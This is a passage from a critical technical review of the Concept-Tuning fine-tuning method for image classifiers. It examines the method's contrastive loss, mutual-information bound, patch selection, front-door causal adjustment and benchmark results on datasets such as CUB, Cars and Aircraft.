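The formula covers one patch position r, and the program presumably averages or sums over all 9 positions. The full training objective is the base loss plus α times L_r, where α is 1 by default, plus a loss for spuriously correlated features.

Suppose there is one positive, a throat patch of the same species with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and one negative, a throat patch of another species with a similarity of 0.5. Then d is e^(0.9/0.07) ≈ 383,500 for the positive and e^(0.5/0.07) ≈ 1,265 for the negative. Their ratio is about 303, so the loss is −log 303 ≈ −5.71.

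The usual supervised contrastive loss can't be negative, because its denominator includes the positive. With the positive added, the loss here would be −log(383,500 / 384,800) ≈ 0.0033. Yang and colleagues leave the positives out of the denominators of both L_r and L_con and give no reason. This may be deliberate, or it may be a notation error that isn't in their code.

Other researchers leave the positive out of the denominator on purpose. *Decoupled Contrastive Learning* (2021) proposed this because, in the self-supervised loss, an easy positive weakens the gradient from informative negatives, and easy negatives weaken the gradient from an informative positive. Fürst and colleagues express the gradient of the usual loss as the gradient without the positive, multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the positive's share of the denominator. In the throat example, 1 − p is 0.0033, so the loss as Yang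 and colleagues write it has a gradient about 300 times larger than the usual loss. *Promise and challenges of heart chamber segmentation from non-contrast CT scans* (2026) also leaves the positive out, to avoid vanishing gradients.

With more negatives, the difference can be much smaller. If every class has 40 keys, a CUB photograph has 199 × 40 = 7,960 negatives. If each negative had a similarity of 0.5, the factor would be 0.96, and leaving out the positive would hardly matter. If training pushed all these similarities down to 0, the factor would fall to 0.02.

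Leaving out the positives could help rare features. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out that in the standard supervised loss, the gradient from a hard negative shrinks as the number of positives in the batch grows. Fürst and colleagues argue that if learning doesn't stall on pairs that already match, the most prominent features get scaled down. But the larger gradient acts on every patch the algorithm selects, including the twig.

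### Does the loss maximise mutual information?

Yang and colleagues justify L_r through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the variables are independent. Their goal is to maximise I(Fᵢʳ; Fⱼʳ), the mutual information between corresponding patches of two photographs of the same class. This is hard to estimate directly, so they rely on the inequality

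I(Fᵢʳ; Fⱼʳ) ≥ log K⁻ − L_r.

If it held, every reduction in L_r would raise a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. They cite earlier work on contrastive losses for it, but the standard result is different. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved that

I(X; Y) ≥ log K − L_NCE,

where L_NCE is InfoNCE, the usual self-supervised contrastive loss, and K counts all the candidates, including the positive. Because the positive is in the denominator, L_NCE can't be negative, and the guaranteed minimum can never exceed log K. L_r has no such floor at zero.

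As written, the inequality of Yang and colleagues can't be correct in general. Suppose that all 200 CUB species are equally common, every matched pair of patches from the same species has a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has 0.5. Then log K⁻ − L_r is 0.4/0.07 = 5.71 for any number of negatives. But if two photographs of a species are independent draws, they have only the species in common, so one patch can give at most log 200 ≈ 5.30 nats of information about the other, which is less than the supposed minimum of 5.71.

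Even with the positive back in the denominator, the loss would not give a valid bound, because Concept-Tuning takes negatives only from other classes. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) explains that the InfoNCE bound requires negatives drawn independently from the whole distribution, so some would belong to the anchor's class by chance. With 7,960 negatives from other classes and perfectly separated species, the corrected loss would be close to zero and the supposed bound close to log 7,961 ≈ 8.98, again above 5.30. With independent draws, about 40 of the negatives would be of the anchor's species, so the loss could hardly fall below log 41 ≈ 3.7 and the bound would stay just under 5.30.

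L_r doesn't give an upper bound either. Poole and colleagues show that leaving out the positive gives an upper bound on mutual information if the score is the exact conditional distribution. Fürst and colleagues show that the bound fails when a neural network supplies the score, as it does here.

Researchers disagree about whether even the standard supervised loss gives a lower bound on the information between a representation and its label. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) derives such a bound with the whole batch in the denominator. Jeong and Hero find that the bound needs an extra term, so lowering the supervised loss doesn't necessarily increase the information. *Self-Contrastive Learning* (2021) proves a bound for a different quantity, the information that two images share beyond their class, and assumes for simplicity that no other image in the batch has the same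 class. None of these results covers a loss with only negatives in the denominator.

The loss may still work despite this flaw in its justification. When Jeong and Hero added the missing term to the supervised loss, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 68.89% to 69.47%, so a valid bound may not matter much in practice. L_r still pulls matching patches together and pushes others apart. But the evidence for it has to come from experiments, because the theory doesn't guarantee that lowering L_r makes rare features more informative.

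Even with a valid bound, the loss would not target only rare features. If most photographs of a gull species show water, making the water patches in those photographs more alike would also increase the mutual information. The loss could then strengthen the model's reliance on a spurious correlation in the target data.

### Does the selection rule find rare features?

The selection rule checks only whether a channel fails to separate the two classes. It doesn't check whether the channel ought to matter or whether pre-training developed it poorly, which are also part of what makes a feature rare. The objections below come from working through the rule, not from experiments.

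A channel for feathers would pass the test for most pairs of birds. It may be one of the best-developed channels in the network, but its weights for two species could easily be equal because every bird has feathers. A channel for wheels could also pass, because wheels are irrelevant to birds. It would probably be almost inactive on a photograph of a finch, and its "most active" position could be anywhere. A channel for twigs or sky could pass in the same way. In the four-channel example, the twig channel is even nearer to zero than the throat channel.

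The rule can also miss a rare feature. If pre-training never formed a throat channel, the rule can't select one, and a crop includes the throat only if some other channel happens to peak there. If a throat channel exists but the classifier gives it a large weight in the wrong direction, its difference is far from zero, so the rule doesn't select it.

The rule picks the 9 channels whose differences are closest to zero, and with 2,048 channels, the choice may depend largely on chance. If the differences followed a normal distribution centred on zero, about 80 channels would lie within 0.05 standard deviations of zero, and the 9 chosen would be only slightly closer than the others. A small change in the weights could replace most of the 9. The new classifier's weights are usually random at the start of fine-tuning, so the choice would be random then too.

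One-to-one matching causes a further problem when the throat is visible in one photograph but hidden in another of the same species. The throat patch must still pair with something, perhaps a leaf, and the loss then pulls the two together. The most confusing class can also differ between photographs of the same species, and the algorithm then selects different channels and possibly different parts of the bird.

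The method could still help rare features. Nine 64 by 64 patches can cover up to 73% of a photograph if they don't overlap, so even a poor rule for choosing patches will often include the throat. Matching also pairs throats with throats across species where it can, which lets the network compare them. The network can learn little from twigs that look much the same behind every species, except by memorising individual photographs.

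The benefit might come from training on patches in general rather than from choosing the right ones. In their ablations, Yang and colleagues varied the loss weights, patch size, temperature and number of keys, but didn't compare the selected patches with randomly placed ones or with patches from the channels that best separate the two classes. If random patches worked as well, the selection rule would be unnecessary. The CUB dataset includes the locations of each bird's throat, tail and other parts, so one could count how many of the selected patches show a part that distinguishes the two species.

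### Patch size, temperature and queue length

Yang and colleagues tried patches between 48 and 96 pixels wide. The best width was 48 pixels on CUB and 64 on their car and aircraft datasets, a difference they attribute to the birds taking up less of the picture. On CUB, accuracy fell from 85.17% to 84.38% when they widened the patches to 96 pixels. They argue that a large patch can cover most of the object and mix rare features with well-developed ones. The result fits their account, but the drop is only 0.79 points, or about 46 test photographs. Larger patches are also more likely to overlap, which would reduce their variety whether or not rare features matter.

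Yang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.05 to 0.5 and got better results with 0.07. A low temperature exaggerates differences in similarity. In the throat example, the positive counts 303 times as much as the negative at 0.07, but only 2.2 times as much at 0.5. At a low temperature, the negatives most similar to the anchor dominate the denominator, and the network has most to learn from these. Yang and colleagues suggest that a low temperature penalises hard examples more but also makes the network less tolerant of them.

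Yang and colleagues tested queues of 5 to 80 keys per class, and the gains levelled off as the queues got longer. A longer queue normally helps contrastive learning because it supplies more comparisons. But CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species. If each key holds the patches of one photograph, a queue of 40 must contain some photographs more than once, and it may include an older version of the anchor, which is a very easy positive. Yang and colleagues also think the gains levelled off because long queues make the comparisons less random and too easy. The best length differed between datasets, but they used 40 keys for all.

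## Does causal adjustment remove the influence of the pre-training data?

Causal adjustment, in the forms researchers have tried so far, probably doesn't remove the influence of the pre-training data. It can separate a real effect from a misleading correlation when certain conditions hold, and several fine-tuning methods that borrow its formulas often improve accuracy. But a pre-training dataset is an unusual confounder, and these methods replace important parts of the formulas, so the gains may well have other causes.

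### Does a feeder attract finches?

Suppose a survey finds that finches visit 77% of gardens with a bird feeder and 23% of those without, a difference of 0.54 in probability. The feeders may not cause all of that difference. People who live near woods might put up more feeders, and finches might be common near woods anyway. Being near woods would then be a confounder, a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect.

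A causal graph shows such assumptions as arrows from causes to effects. Here a feeder (F) puts seed in the garden (Z), and seed attracts finches (Y), so F → Z → Y. A nearby wood (U) affects both feeders and finches, so U → F and U → Y. These invented numbers complete the example, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Half of the gardens are near a wood.
- A garden has a feeder with probability 0.8 near a wood and 0.2 elsewhere.
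- A garden has seed with probability 0.9 if it has a feeder and 0.1 if it doesn't.
- Finches visit with probability 0.1 + 0.3Z + 0.5U.

Since 80% of the gardens with feeders are near a wood, finches visit them with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.77. The same sum for gardens without feeders gives 0.23.

An experiment would put up feeders regardless of where the gardens are. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this approach to causality, writes such an intervention as do(F = 1). This intervention removes the arrow from U to F, because the wood no longer affects which gardens have feeders. If every garden had a feeder, half would still be near a wood, so finches would visit with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.62. If no garden had a feeder, the probability would be 0.38. The causal effect is therefore 0.24, less than half of the observed difference.

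### Adjusting with or without the confounder

If the survey recorded which gardens are near a wood, back-door adjustment could recover the 0.24 without an experiment. The name refers to the path F ← U → Y, which leaves F through an arrow that points into it. The formula splits the data by the confounder, then averages the groups according to how common they are overall:

P(Y | do(F)) = Σᵤ P(Y | F, U = u) P(U = u).

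Among gardens with a feeder, finches visit 87% of those near a wood and 37% of the others. Half of all gardens are near a wood, so weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 62%. The raw figure is 77% because 80% of the gardens with feeders are near a wood.

Front-door adjustment works even if nobody recorded the woods. It relies on an intermediate variable, in this case seed:

P(Y | do(F)) = Σ_z P(Z = z | F) Σ_f P(F = f) P(Y | F = f, Z = z).

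The inner sum needs the share of gardens that finches visit for each combination of feeder and seed:

| | No feeder | Feeder | Average over all gardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Seed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Seed adds 0.3 in both columns. Gardens with feeders are also 0.3 higher in both rows, but only because more of them are near a wood. Averaging each row over all gardens removes the wood's contribution and leaves the effect of seed. The result is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62 with a feeder and 0.38 without one, so the formula recovers the causal effect of 0.24.

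Pearl gives three conditions for using the front door:

- Every causal path from F to Y goes through Z.
- No back-door path from F to Z is open.
- F blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

The formula would fail if woods also scattered seed into gardens, because the wood would then confound both the effect of feeders on seed and the effect of seed on finches. The data must also contain every combination of F and Z. If every garden with a feeder had seed and no other garden did, two cells of the table would be empty, and we could not tell the effect of the seed from that of the wood using the survey.

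### Can a pre-training dataset be a confounder?

Yang and colleagues use front-door adjustment to reduce the influence of spuriously correlated features. In their causal graph, the confounder is the pre-training dataset, Dᵖ, which influences the features F that the network extracts from a picture. F influences the label Y, and Dᵖ also influences Y directly, which creates the back-door path F ← Dᵖ → Y. For example, if people often appear with horses in the pre-training pictures, the network may label a picture of a carriage and a person "horse".

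Like Concept-Tuning, an earlier method treated pre-training as a confounder, and reviewers criticised it on this point. The objections to Concept-Tuning here come from working through its formulas, not from published criticism.

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded network has only one pre-training dataset, and a factor that never varies can't create a correlation. If every garden in the survey were near a wood, finches would visit 87% of those with feeders and 63% of those without, so the observed difference would already be 0.24 and would need no adjustment.

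We could let the dataset vary by imagining many engineers who download different networks. Salman and colleagues did something similar when they compared networks from skewed and balanced sources. The dataset then influences the features, but it has no direct influence on the correct label, since a bird's species doesn't depend on which network someone downloaded. If Y is instead the network's prediction, the dataset influences it through the features and the weights that process them. We want to remove this influence, but it isn't confounding in the sense of the garden example.

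A setting such as a garden would be a better confounder because it varies from picture to picture and affects both which species appears and whether there is a feeder. But it would also mislead a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, so adjusting for it would not specifically address negative transfer.

The target data may not contain the correlation. In the earlier two-feature classifier, the harmful feeder weight came from pre-training, and none of the target photographs showed a feeder. No formula that averages over those photographs could detect the problem, because they contain no association between feeders and labels.

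### Splitting up what the network knows

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, make the confounder vary by treating "pre-trained knowledge" as separate pieces and applying the back-door formula to them. Few-shot learning means training a classifier on very few pictures per class, here one or five. In their example, most of the training pictures of dogs show yellow grass, so the classifier mistakes a lion on yellow grass for a dog. A stronger pre-trained network could make this worse because it has better features for grass and colour. They report that a stronger network was more accurate on average but less accurate on test pictures unlike the training pictures.

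One version of their method divides the network's channels into equal groups. A ResNet-10, for instance, has 512 channels in its last layer, which could form 8 groups of 64. The classifier makes a prediction from each group alone, ignoring inactive channels, and the method averages the predictions:

P(Y | do(x)) = (1/8) Σᵢ P(Y | [x]ᵢ),

where [x]ᵢ is the part of the picture's features in group i. A different version uses the pre-training classes as the pieces. It adds to the picture's features the average features of each pre-training class, weighted by how strongly the network associates the picture with that class. The main experiments combine the two.

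Causal adjustment raised accuracy consistently, and by more when there were fewer training pictures. On miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, the accuracy of a linear classifier on ResNet-10 features rose from 56.3% to 60.1% with one picture per class, and from 76.4% to 78.0% with five. Networks trained on miniImageNet also improved on CUB's birds, in tasks with only a few species each. Their accuracy rose from 42.3% to 45.1% with one picture per species.

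Better accuracy doesn't show that the method removed a confounder. Yue and colleagues also used heat maps to measure how much the classifier focused on the object rather than the background. With the linear classifier, this score rose only from 25.2% to 26.7% with one picture per class and from 29.0% to 29.9% with five. We might expect a bigger change if the classifier had largely stopped using the background. The method also helped at every level of similarity between test and training pictures, which suggests a general improvement at least as much as the removal of misleading context.

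Averaging over groups of channels could help for a simpler reason, which is that it resembles an ensemble of small classifiers and so tends to reduce overfitting when there are few examples. It might also help weak features. If the throat and wing channels are in different groups, the throat's group has to make its prediction without the wing. But a group that contains only grass and sky channels has the same weight in the average as any other.

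In the published reviews of *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (NeurIPS 2020), one reviewer asked whether a sample of the confounder is a dataset drawn from a collection of datasets, a set of network weights, or both. The reviewer also asked for reasons for the arrows in the causal graph, and disputed the claim that ordinary training approaches the causal effect as the number of pictures grows. If every picture of a lion shows grass, grass predicts "lion" however many pictures there are.

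The researchers' reply did not convince that reviewer, who wrote that the work was not ready for publication. Another reviewer, who had asked how the method prevents causal factors from spreading across several groups of channels, found the reply mostly satisfactory. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the paper solid but agreed that the concern about what kind of confounding the method can resolve was valid, and suggested that the final version address it fully. The paper discusses whether images cause labels or labels cause images, as the critical reviewer had requested, but it still describes the confounder as pre-trained knowledge, "e.g., the dataset" and the model trained on that dataset.

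*Disentangle and Remerge* (2022) nearly acknowledges the problem of a fixed confounder. It uses back-door adjustment to train an object detector with help from a pre-trained teacher model. According to the paper, the pre-trained model's semantic knowledge cannot be measured because the input domain is constant for a given task. The method therefore adjusts instead for general knowledge, shared across many tasks, about how to tell objects from the background.

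### Concept-Tuning's front door

Yang and colleagues rejected back-door adjustment because it requires access to the pre-training data, which are often unavailable or too large to divide into groups. In their front-door formula, F is the photograph's features and the intermediate variable Z is a set of patches. The outer sum should average over patches, and the inner sum should average over the features of photographs in general.

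Computing those sums exactly would mean running the classifier on a vast number of combinations. Concept-Tuning instead averages the inputs and runs the classifier once:

P(Y | do(F)) ≈ softmax[ φ( Σ_f P(f) f, Σ_z P(z | F) z ) ],

where φ is a classifier that gives each class a score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Yue and colleagues had used the same shortcut for their pre-training classes. It replaces the ordinary average of several probabilities with a normalised geometric mean, which is the same as averaging the scores before the softmax. If the classifier is linear, averaging the scores is in turn the same as averaging the inputs.

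The shortcut causes only a small error in the garden example. Applying the geometric mean to the table gives 0.64 with a feeder and 0.36 without one, a difference of 0.27 instead of 0.24. The error can be larger when the probabilities are extreme. For instance, the ordinary average of 0.99 and 0.5 is 0.745, while their normalised geometric mean is about 0.91.

Two attention modules then supply the averages. (Attention is a way for a network to compute weights for different parts of its input and combine the parts accordingly.) Take a ResNet-50, whose final feature map has 2,048 channels at 49 positions:

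1. Patch attention compares the positions with one another and forms weighted averages of their features. This stands for the average over Z.
2. Channel attention compares every channel with every other across the photograph and uses the similarities to mix them. This stands for the average over F.
3. The program combines the two results and uses them to set the mean and variance of a random summary, Ẑ, which has 512 numbers.
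4. A classifier predicts the label from Ẑ.

The loss for spuriously correlated features is

L_s = L_CE(P(Y | do(F)), y) + KL[ N(μ, σ), N(0, 1) ].

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy between the adjusted prediction and the correct label y. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of Ẑ for this photograph, with mean μ and variance σ, is from a standard normal distribution. If Ẑ had that distribution for every photograph, it would contain no information about any of them. The penalty therefore pushes the network to discard information that doesn't help predict the label.

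Yang and colleagues give L_s a weight of 0.005 in the full training objective and the main classifier's ordinary cross-entropy a weight of 1, so the shared features train mostly on the unadjusted prediction. If feeders predict species in the target data, the network can still lower the ordinary loss by using them.

### Is this still the front-door formula?

The average over F should cover all photographs, just as the garden formula averages over gardens with and without feeders, so it should be the same for every test photograph. But channel attention computes it from the features of each test photograph alone. Yang and colleagues' notation reflects this difference, with P(F = f) in the formula but P(F = f | F) in the description of the attention modules.

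This substitution can undo the adjustment. If we give each garden's own value of F all the weight in the inner sum, the formula becomes

Σ_z P(Z = z | F) P(Y | F, Z = z) = P(Y | F),

which is the ordinary observed probability. The results are 0.77 and 0.23 again, and the difference is back to 0.54. Channel attention does more than copy the photograph's features, so the match isn't exact, but it brings in no information from other photographs.

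Using the true average over photographs would create a different problem. That average is the same for every image, so in a linear classifier it only adds a constant to each class's score. The adjusted classifier would then be an ordinary linear classifier on the patches, with a constant that training could have learned anyway.

The order of fitting and averaging also matters. In the garden example, we estimate the four cells of the table from the survey, then average them, and don't fit the result to the survey. Concept-Tuning instead trains the averaged prediction directly on the labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when predictions match the observed frequencies, so a flexible enough model would learn the confounded answer even with the correct average. In the garden example, such training could change the row averages from 0.35 and 0.65 to about 0.16 and 0.84. The formula would then give 0.23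 and 0.77, the same figures the adjustment was meant to correct.

The intermediate variable is also a problem. The garden survey includes gardens with a feeder but no seed and gardens with seed but no feeder, and the formula depends on these cases. In Concept-Tuning, the patches are part of the features, so a patch from one photograph never occurs with the full features of another, and there are no labels for such combinations. The classifier's predictions for them would be guesses that could not be checked against the data.

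L_s raised accuracy, and attention modules can help a network focus on relevant parts of a picture. But crediting the causal formula for the gain would require a comparison that keeps the modules and the penalty and changes only how the network computes the averages.

### What does the information penalty guarantee?

Yang and colleagues add the KL penalty because their approximation leaves F and Z "not fully disconnected". But front-door adjustment needs the link between F and Z, because the whole causal effect passes through it. If seed were equally likely with and without a feeder, the formula would give an effect of zero. The adjustment removes the link only in its inner step, which estimates what would happen if someone set Z directly. A strong enough penalty would therefore remove the useful signal along with the misleading one, although the classification loss works against this.

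They also give a theoretical reason for the penalty. Their proposition is

I(Ẑ; Dᵖ) ≤ I(Ẑ; F) − I(F; Y),

where I is mutual information. The left side is what the summary reveals about the pre-training dataset. On the right, I(F; Y) is what the features reveal about the label. If Ẑ kept only this much information about the features, the right side would be zero, and Ẑ would reveal nothing about the dataset.

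The proof begins with the fact that the program computes Ẑ from F. Ẑ therefore can't reveal more about the dataset and the label together than it reveals about F:

I(Ẑ; Dᵖ) + I(Ẑ; Y | Dᵖ) ≤ I(Ẑ; F).

The second term is the information Ẑ gives about the label once the dataset is known. The proof assumes that the label and the dataset are independent, which makes this term at least I(Ẑ; Y). It also assumes that Ẑ keeps all the information F contains about the label, so I(Ẑ; Y) equals I(F; Y).

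The independence assumption conflicts with the causal graph, which has an arrow from the dataset to the label. Without that arrow there is no back-door path and no confounding, so the proof applies only when the problem that the method is supposed to solve is absent.

A small example shows that the proposition can fail without independence. Suppose Dᵖ is a fair coin toss and that F, Y and Ẑ always equal it. Ẑ then reveals one bit about the dataset, but the right side of the inequality is 1 − 1 = 0. Following the same proof without the assumption gives

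I(Ẑ; Dᵖ) ≤ I(Ẑ; F) − I(F; Y) + I(Y; Dᵖ).

Even at its best, this bound allows the summary to reveal as much about the pre-training dataset as the label does.

If there is only one pre-training dataset, I(Ẑ; Dᵖ) is zero because there is no uncertainty about the dataset. The proposition is then true, but it would also hold for plain fine-tuning, or for a network that labels every bird at a feeder as a finch.

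The penalty could still help in practice. If feeders appear at random in the target photographs, information about them doesn't improve the predictions, and the penalty pushes the network to discard it. But if feeders predict species in those photographs, Ẑ has to keep information about them to satisfy the proof's assumption that it keeps everything relevant to the label. And if no target photograph shows a feeder, feeders can't affect the penalty, because the program computes it only on those photographs.

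### Three pre-trained models as strata

Chen and colleagues use back-door adjustment to correct parameter imbalance, the unequal treatment of classes that a model inherits from pre-training. Their confounder is an "incomplete semantic factor", such as recognising a dog only from its head. In their causal graph, it influences both the picture and the predicted label.

They can't list all such factors, so they use three models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, to represent three of them. They fine-tune each model with logit adjustment, which corrects for unequal class frequencies in the fine-tuning data, then combine the outputs:

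P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(Y | b, c) P(c), with P(c) = 1/3.

Here c is one of the three factors, and b is the picture's representation after correcting for class frequencies. Using several models instead of a single confounder at least gives the formula something that varies.

Accuracy rose on all three of their datasets compared with LIFT, which fine-tunes a single CLIP model:

| Dataset | LIFT | Three models combined |
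|---|---|---|
| Places365-LT | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 79.1% | 82.0% |

The gains over the best competing method on each dataset were smaller, between 1.5 and 1.8 points.

With equal weights, the formula averages the models' predictions, just as an ordinary ensemble does. Ensembles usually improve accuracy because models make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them. The results should therefore look much the same whether or not the three models represent a confounder.

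The ablation on ImageNet-LT looks a lot like ordinary ensembling. It covers classes with many, some or few fine-tuning images. The share of errors removed follows from the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report:

| Fine-tuning images per class | Average of the three single models | Three models combined | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 80.2% | 82.2% | 10% |
| 20 to 100 | 76.4% | 78.8% | 10% |
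| Fewer than 20 | 72.0% | 75.0% | 11% |

Combining the models removed about a tenth of the errors in every group. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the classes with the fewest images gained the most in percentage points, but those classes also had the most errors to begin with. Combining any two of the three models also did better than the best single model. Breaking the results down by how common the classes were in pre-training is a better test of the causal explanation, but the gains for the rare classes were small there too.

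Chen and colleagues offer two more direct pieces of evidence for confounding. They compare P(Y | X) with P(Y | do(X)) on four pictures and take the difference as a sign of confounding. But an ensemble's output usually differs from that of a single model, so we would expect a difference even without confounding.

The other evidence comes from an experiment with generated pictures of six classes, including birds, dogs and trucks. One small network was trained on equal numbers of pictures of two parts, such as a bird's head and body, and another on 90 pictures of one part for every 10 of the other. The second network did worse on a test set with equal numbers of each. This shows that a network can struggle with parts it has rarely seen. It doesn't show confounding by a spurious feature, because the split seems to have been the same in every class, so seeing a head rather than a body gave no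 clue to the label.

Studies also disagree about where the imbalance comes from. *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning* reports almost the opposite problem in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data. Fine-tuning made the pre-trained models less balanced between classes and lowered their performance below the zero-shot level. Both findings can be true. In Chen and colleagues' zero-shot tests on ImageNet-LT, CLIP scored 67.9% on the classes with the most fine-tuning images and 66.0% on those with the fewest. Its accuracy therefore varied little with how common a class was in the target dataset, even though it was much lower on classes that seemed rare in pre-training.

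*LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) also combines models, but without a causal argument. It uses model soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned models, on datasets with unequal class sizes. The paper describes a trade-off in which light fine-tuning methods preserve CLIP's accuracy on rare classes but sacrifice accuracy on common ones.

Chen and colleagues' experiments lack a control that combines three separately fine-tuned CLIP models. This ensemble would use the same amount of computation as the mixed ensemble, about three times that of a single model. If it did as well as the mixed ensemble, different pre-training data would not matter. If it did worse, models with different pre-training would make a better ensemble, but that result would not need a confounder to explain it. A test on pictures with hidden heads or bodies could then show whether the mixed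 ensemble gains most where the models rely on different parts.

Even a good mixed ensemble can't supply a feature that all of its models lack. CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP probably share many weaknesses, because largely the same concepts are rare across web datasets.

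## What do the experiments with Concept-Tuning show?

Concept-Tuning usually classifies images more accurately than other fine-tuning methods, especially when the classes differ only in small details. With the full training data, the rare-feature loss alone does almost as well as both losses together. The spurious-feature loss helps most when training images are scarce. But the experiments don't show that either loss works by repairing flaws from pre-training.

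### Accuracy on eight datasets

Yang and colleagues ran their main tests in 2023 on a ResNet-50 that had been pre-trained on ImageNet with labels. The target datasets cover birds, cars, aircraft, vegetables, everyday objects and skin lesions, and range from about 3,000 training images (Caltech101) to 50,000 (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They compared Concept-Tuning with plain fine-tuning and eight other methods, and averaged three runs of each:

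| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Best rival | Rare-feature loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 78.01% | 82.93% (Bi-tuning) | 84.86% | 85.02% |
| Cars | 87.20% | 91.68% (Core-tuning) | 92.66% | 92.90% |
| Aircraft | 81.13% | 87.88% (COIN) | 88.84% | 89.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.33% | 97.43% (COIN) | 97.54% | 97.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.56% | 86.09% (Core-tuning) | 85.96% | 85.59% |
| Vegetable | 88.10% | 89.60% (Bi-tuning) | 89.79% | 90.10% |
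| ISIC (skin lesions) | 86.07% | 86.61% (COIN) | 86.63% | 86.01% |
| Caltech101 | 92.20% | 92.76% (Co-tuning) | 92.97% | 93.15% |
| Average | 86.56% | 88.90% (COIN) | 89.91% | 89.99% |

Bi-tuning, Core-tuning and COIN all add a contrastive loss on whole images, as Concept-Tuning's base loss does. Co-tuning instead uses the relationship between the pre-training classes and the target classes.

Concept-Tuning beats COIN by 1.09 points on average and by 1.77 points on Aircraft. Yang and colleagues write that it beats all competitors by 1.34 points on average, and they claim a lead of 2.94 points on Aircraft, but both figures are its leads over Core-tuning, which has a lower average than COIN.

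Much of the improvement over plain fine-tuning comes from the base loss. In their ablations, Yang and colleagues reuse Bi-tuning's results for the base loss, which average 88.14%. Of the 3.43 points the full method gains over plain fine-tuning, 1.58 come from the base loss, 1.77 from adding the rare-feature loss, and 0.08 from then adding the spurious-feature loss.

CUB, Cars and Aircraft account for about four-fifths of Concept-Tuning's average lead over COIN. This fits the rare-feature explanation, because classifying ImageNet pictures seldom requires the small details that separate two models of car. But any method that trains on close-up crops might do well on such datasets, whether or not pre-training had neglected those details. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains on the two CIFAR datasets to low resolution. The original pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a small patch contains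 very little detail.

The comparison may also favour Concept-Tuning slightly, because Yang and colleagues used validation data to tune it but ran the competing methods with default settings from earlier papers. They don't seem to have tuned it very aggressively, though, since they kept the same loss weights and patch size on every dataset, and smaller patches worked better on CUB.

### The two losses do much of the same work

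With the full training data, adding the spurious-feature loss to the rare-feature loss raised accuracy on five datasets and lowered it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ISIC. On ISIC, the full method was slightly less accurate than plain fine-tuning. If the margins that Yang and colleagues report are standard deviations over the three runs, the gains on CUB and Cars are about as large as the uncertainty from having so few runs. The gain of 0.81 points on Aircraft and the drops of 0.37 on CIFAR-100 and 0.62 on ISIC are each more than three times that uncertainty. So the spurious-feature loss probably has real effects, improving accuracy on some datasets and reducing it on others.

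The spurious-feature loss looks more useful in the ablation, where Yang and colleagues also tried it without the rare-feature loss. They tested its two parts separately as well: the attention modules that stand in for front-door adjustment, and the KL penalty, which pushes the network to discard information.

| Added to the base loss | CUB | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.93% | 88.47% | 84.01% |
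| Attention modules without the penalty | 83.36% | 90.49% | 86.29% |
| Full spurious-feature loss | 84.21% | 91.84% | 87.46% |
| Rare-feature loss | 84.86% | 92.66% | 88.84% |
| Rare-feature loss and attention modules without the penalty | 84.92% | 92.55% | 89.11% |
| Both full losses | 85.02% | 92.90% | 89.65% |

On Cars, adding only the rare-feature loss to the base loss raises accuracy by 4.19 points, and adding only the spurious-feature loss raises it by 3.37. If the two losses corrected separate errors, using both should raise accuracy by about 7.6 points, but it rises by only 4.43. The gains overlap similarly on CUB and Aircraft.

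One explanation for the overlap between the two gains is that both losses mainly reduce overfitting, so adding the second helps less. Yang and colleagues' training curves for Cars are consistent with this, since all the methods reached similar accuracy on the training images but differed on the test images. The overlap doesn't rule out their account, though. For example, the fine-tuned network might misclassify a bird because a strong feeder feature outweighs a weak throat feature. Either strengthening the throat feature or weakening the feeder feature could correct that error, so the gains would overlap even if both losses worked as intended.

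The ablation is less favourable to the causal adjustment. When the rare-feature loss is already used, adding the attention modules without the penalty changes accuracy by +0.06 points on CUB, −0.11 on Cars and +0.27 on Aircraft. Adding the penalty then raises accuracy by 0.10, 0.35 and 0.54 points, respectively. Most of the spurious-feature loss's contribution to the full method therefore comes from the penalty, and penalties of this kind can reduce overfitting whether or not the causal argument is correct.

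### Fewer training images

Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on CUB, Cars and Aircraft with 15%, 30% and 50% of the training images. With 15% of CUB, there are only four or five photographs per species. Adding the spurious-feature loss to the rare-feature loss changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Share of training images | CUB | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +2.55 | +2.32 | +1.03 |
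| 30% | +2.02 | +1.42 | +1.05 |
| 50% | +0.70 | +0.97 | +0.36 |
| 100% | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.81 |

This is the best evidence for the spurious-feature loss. Wang and Russakovsky found that inherited gender bias often faded as they added fine-tuning images, so a loss that removed inherited correlations should help most when there are few images. But the same pattern would appear if the loss only reduced overfitting, which is also worst with few images.

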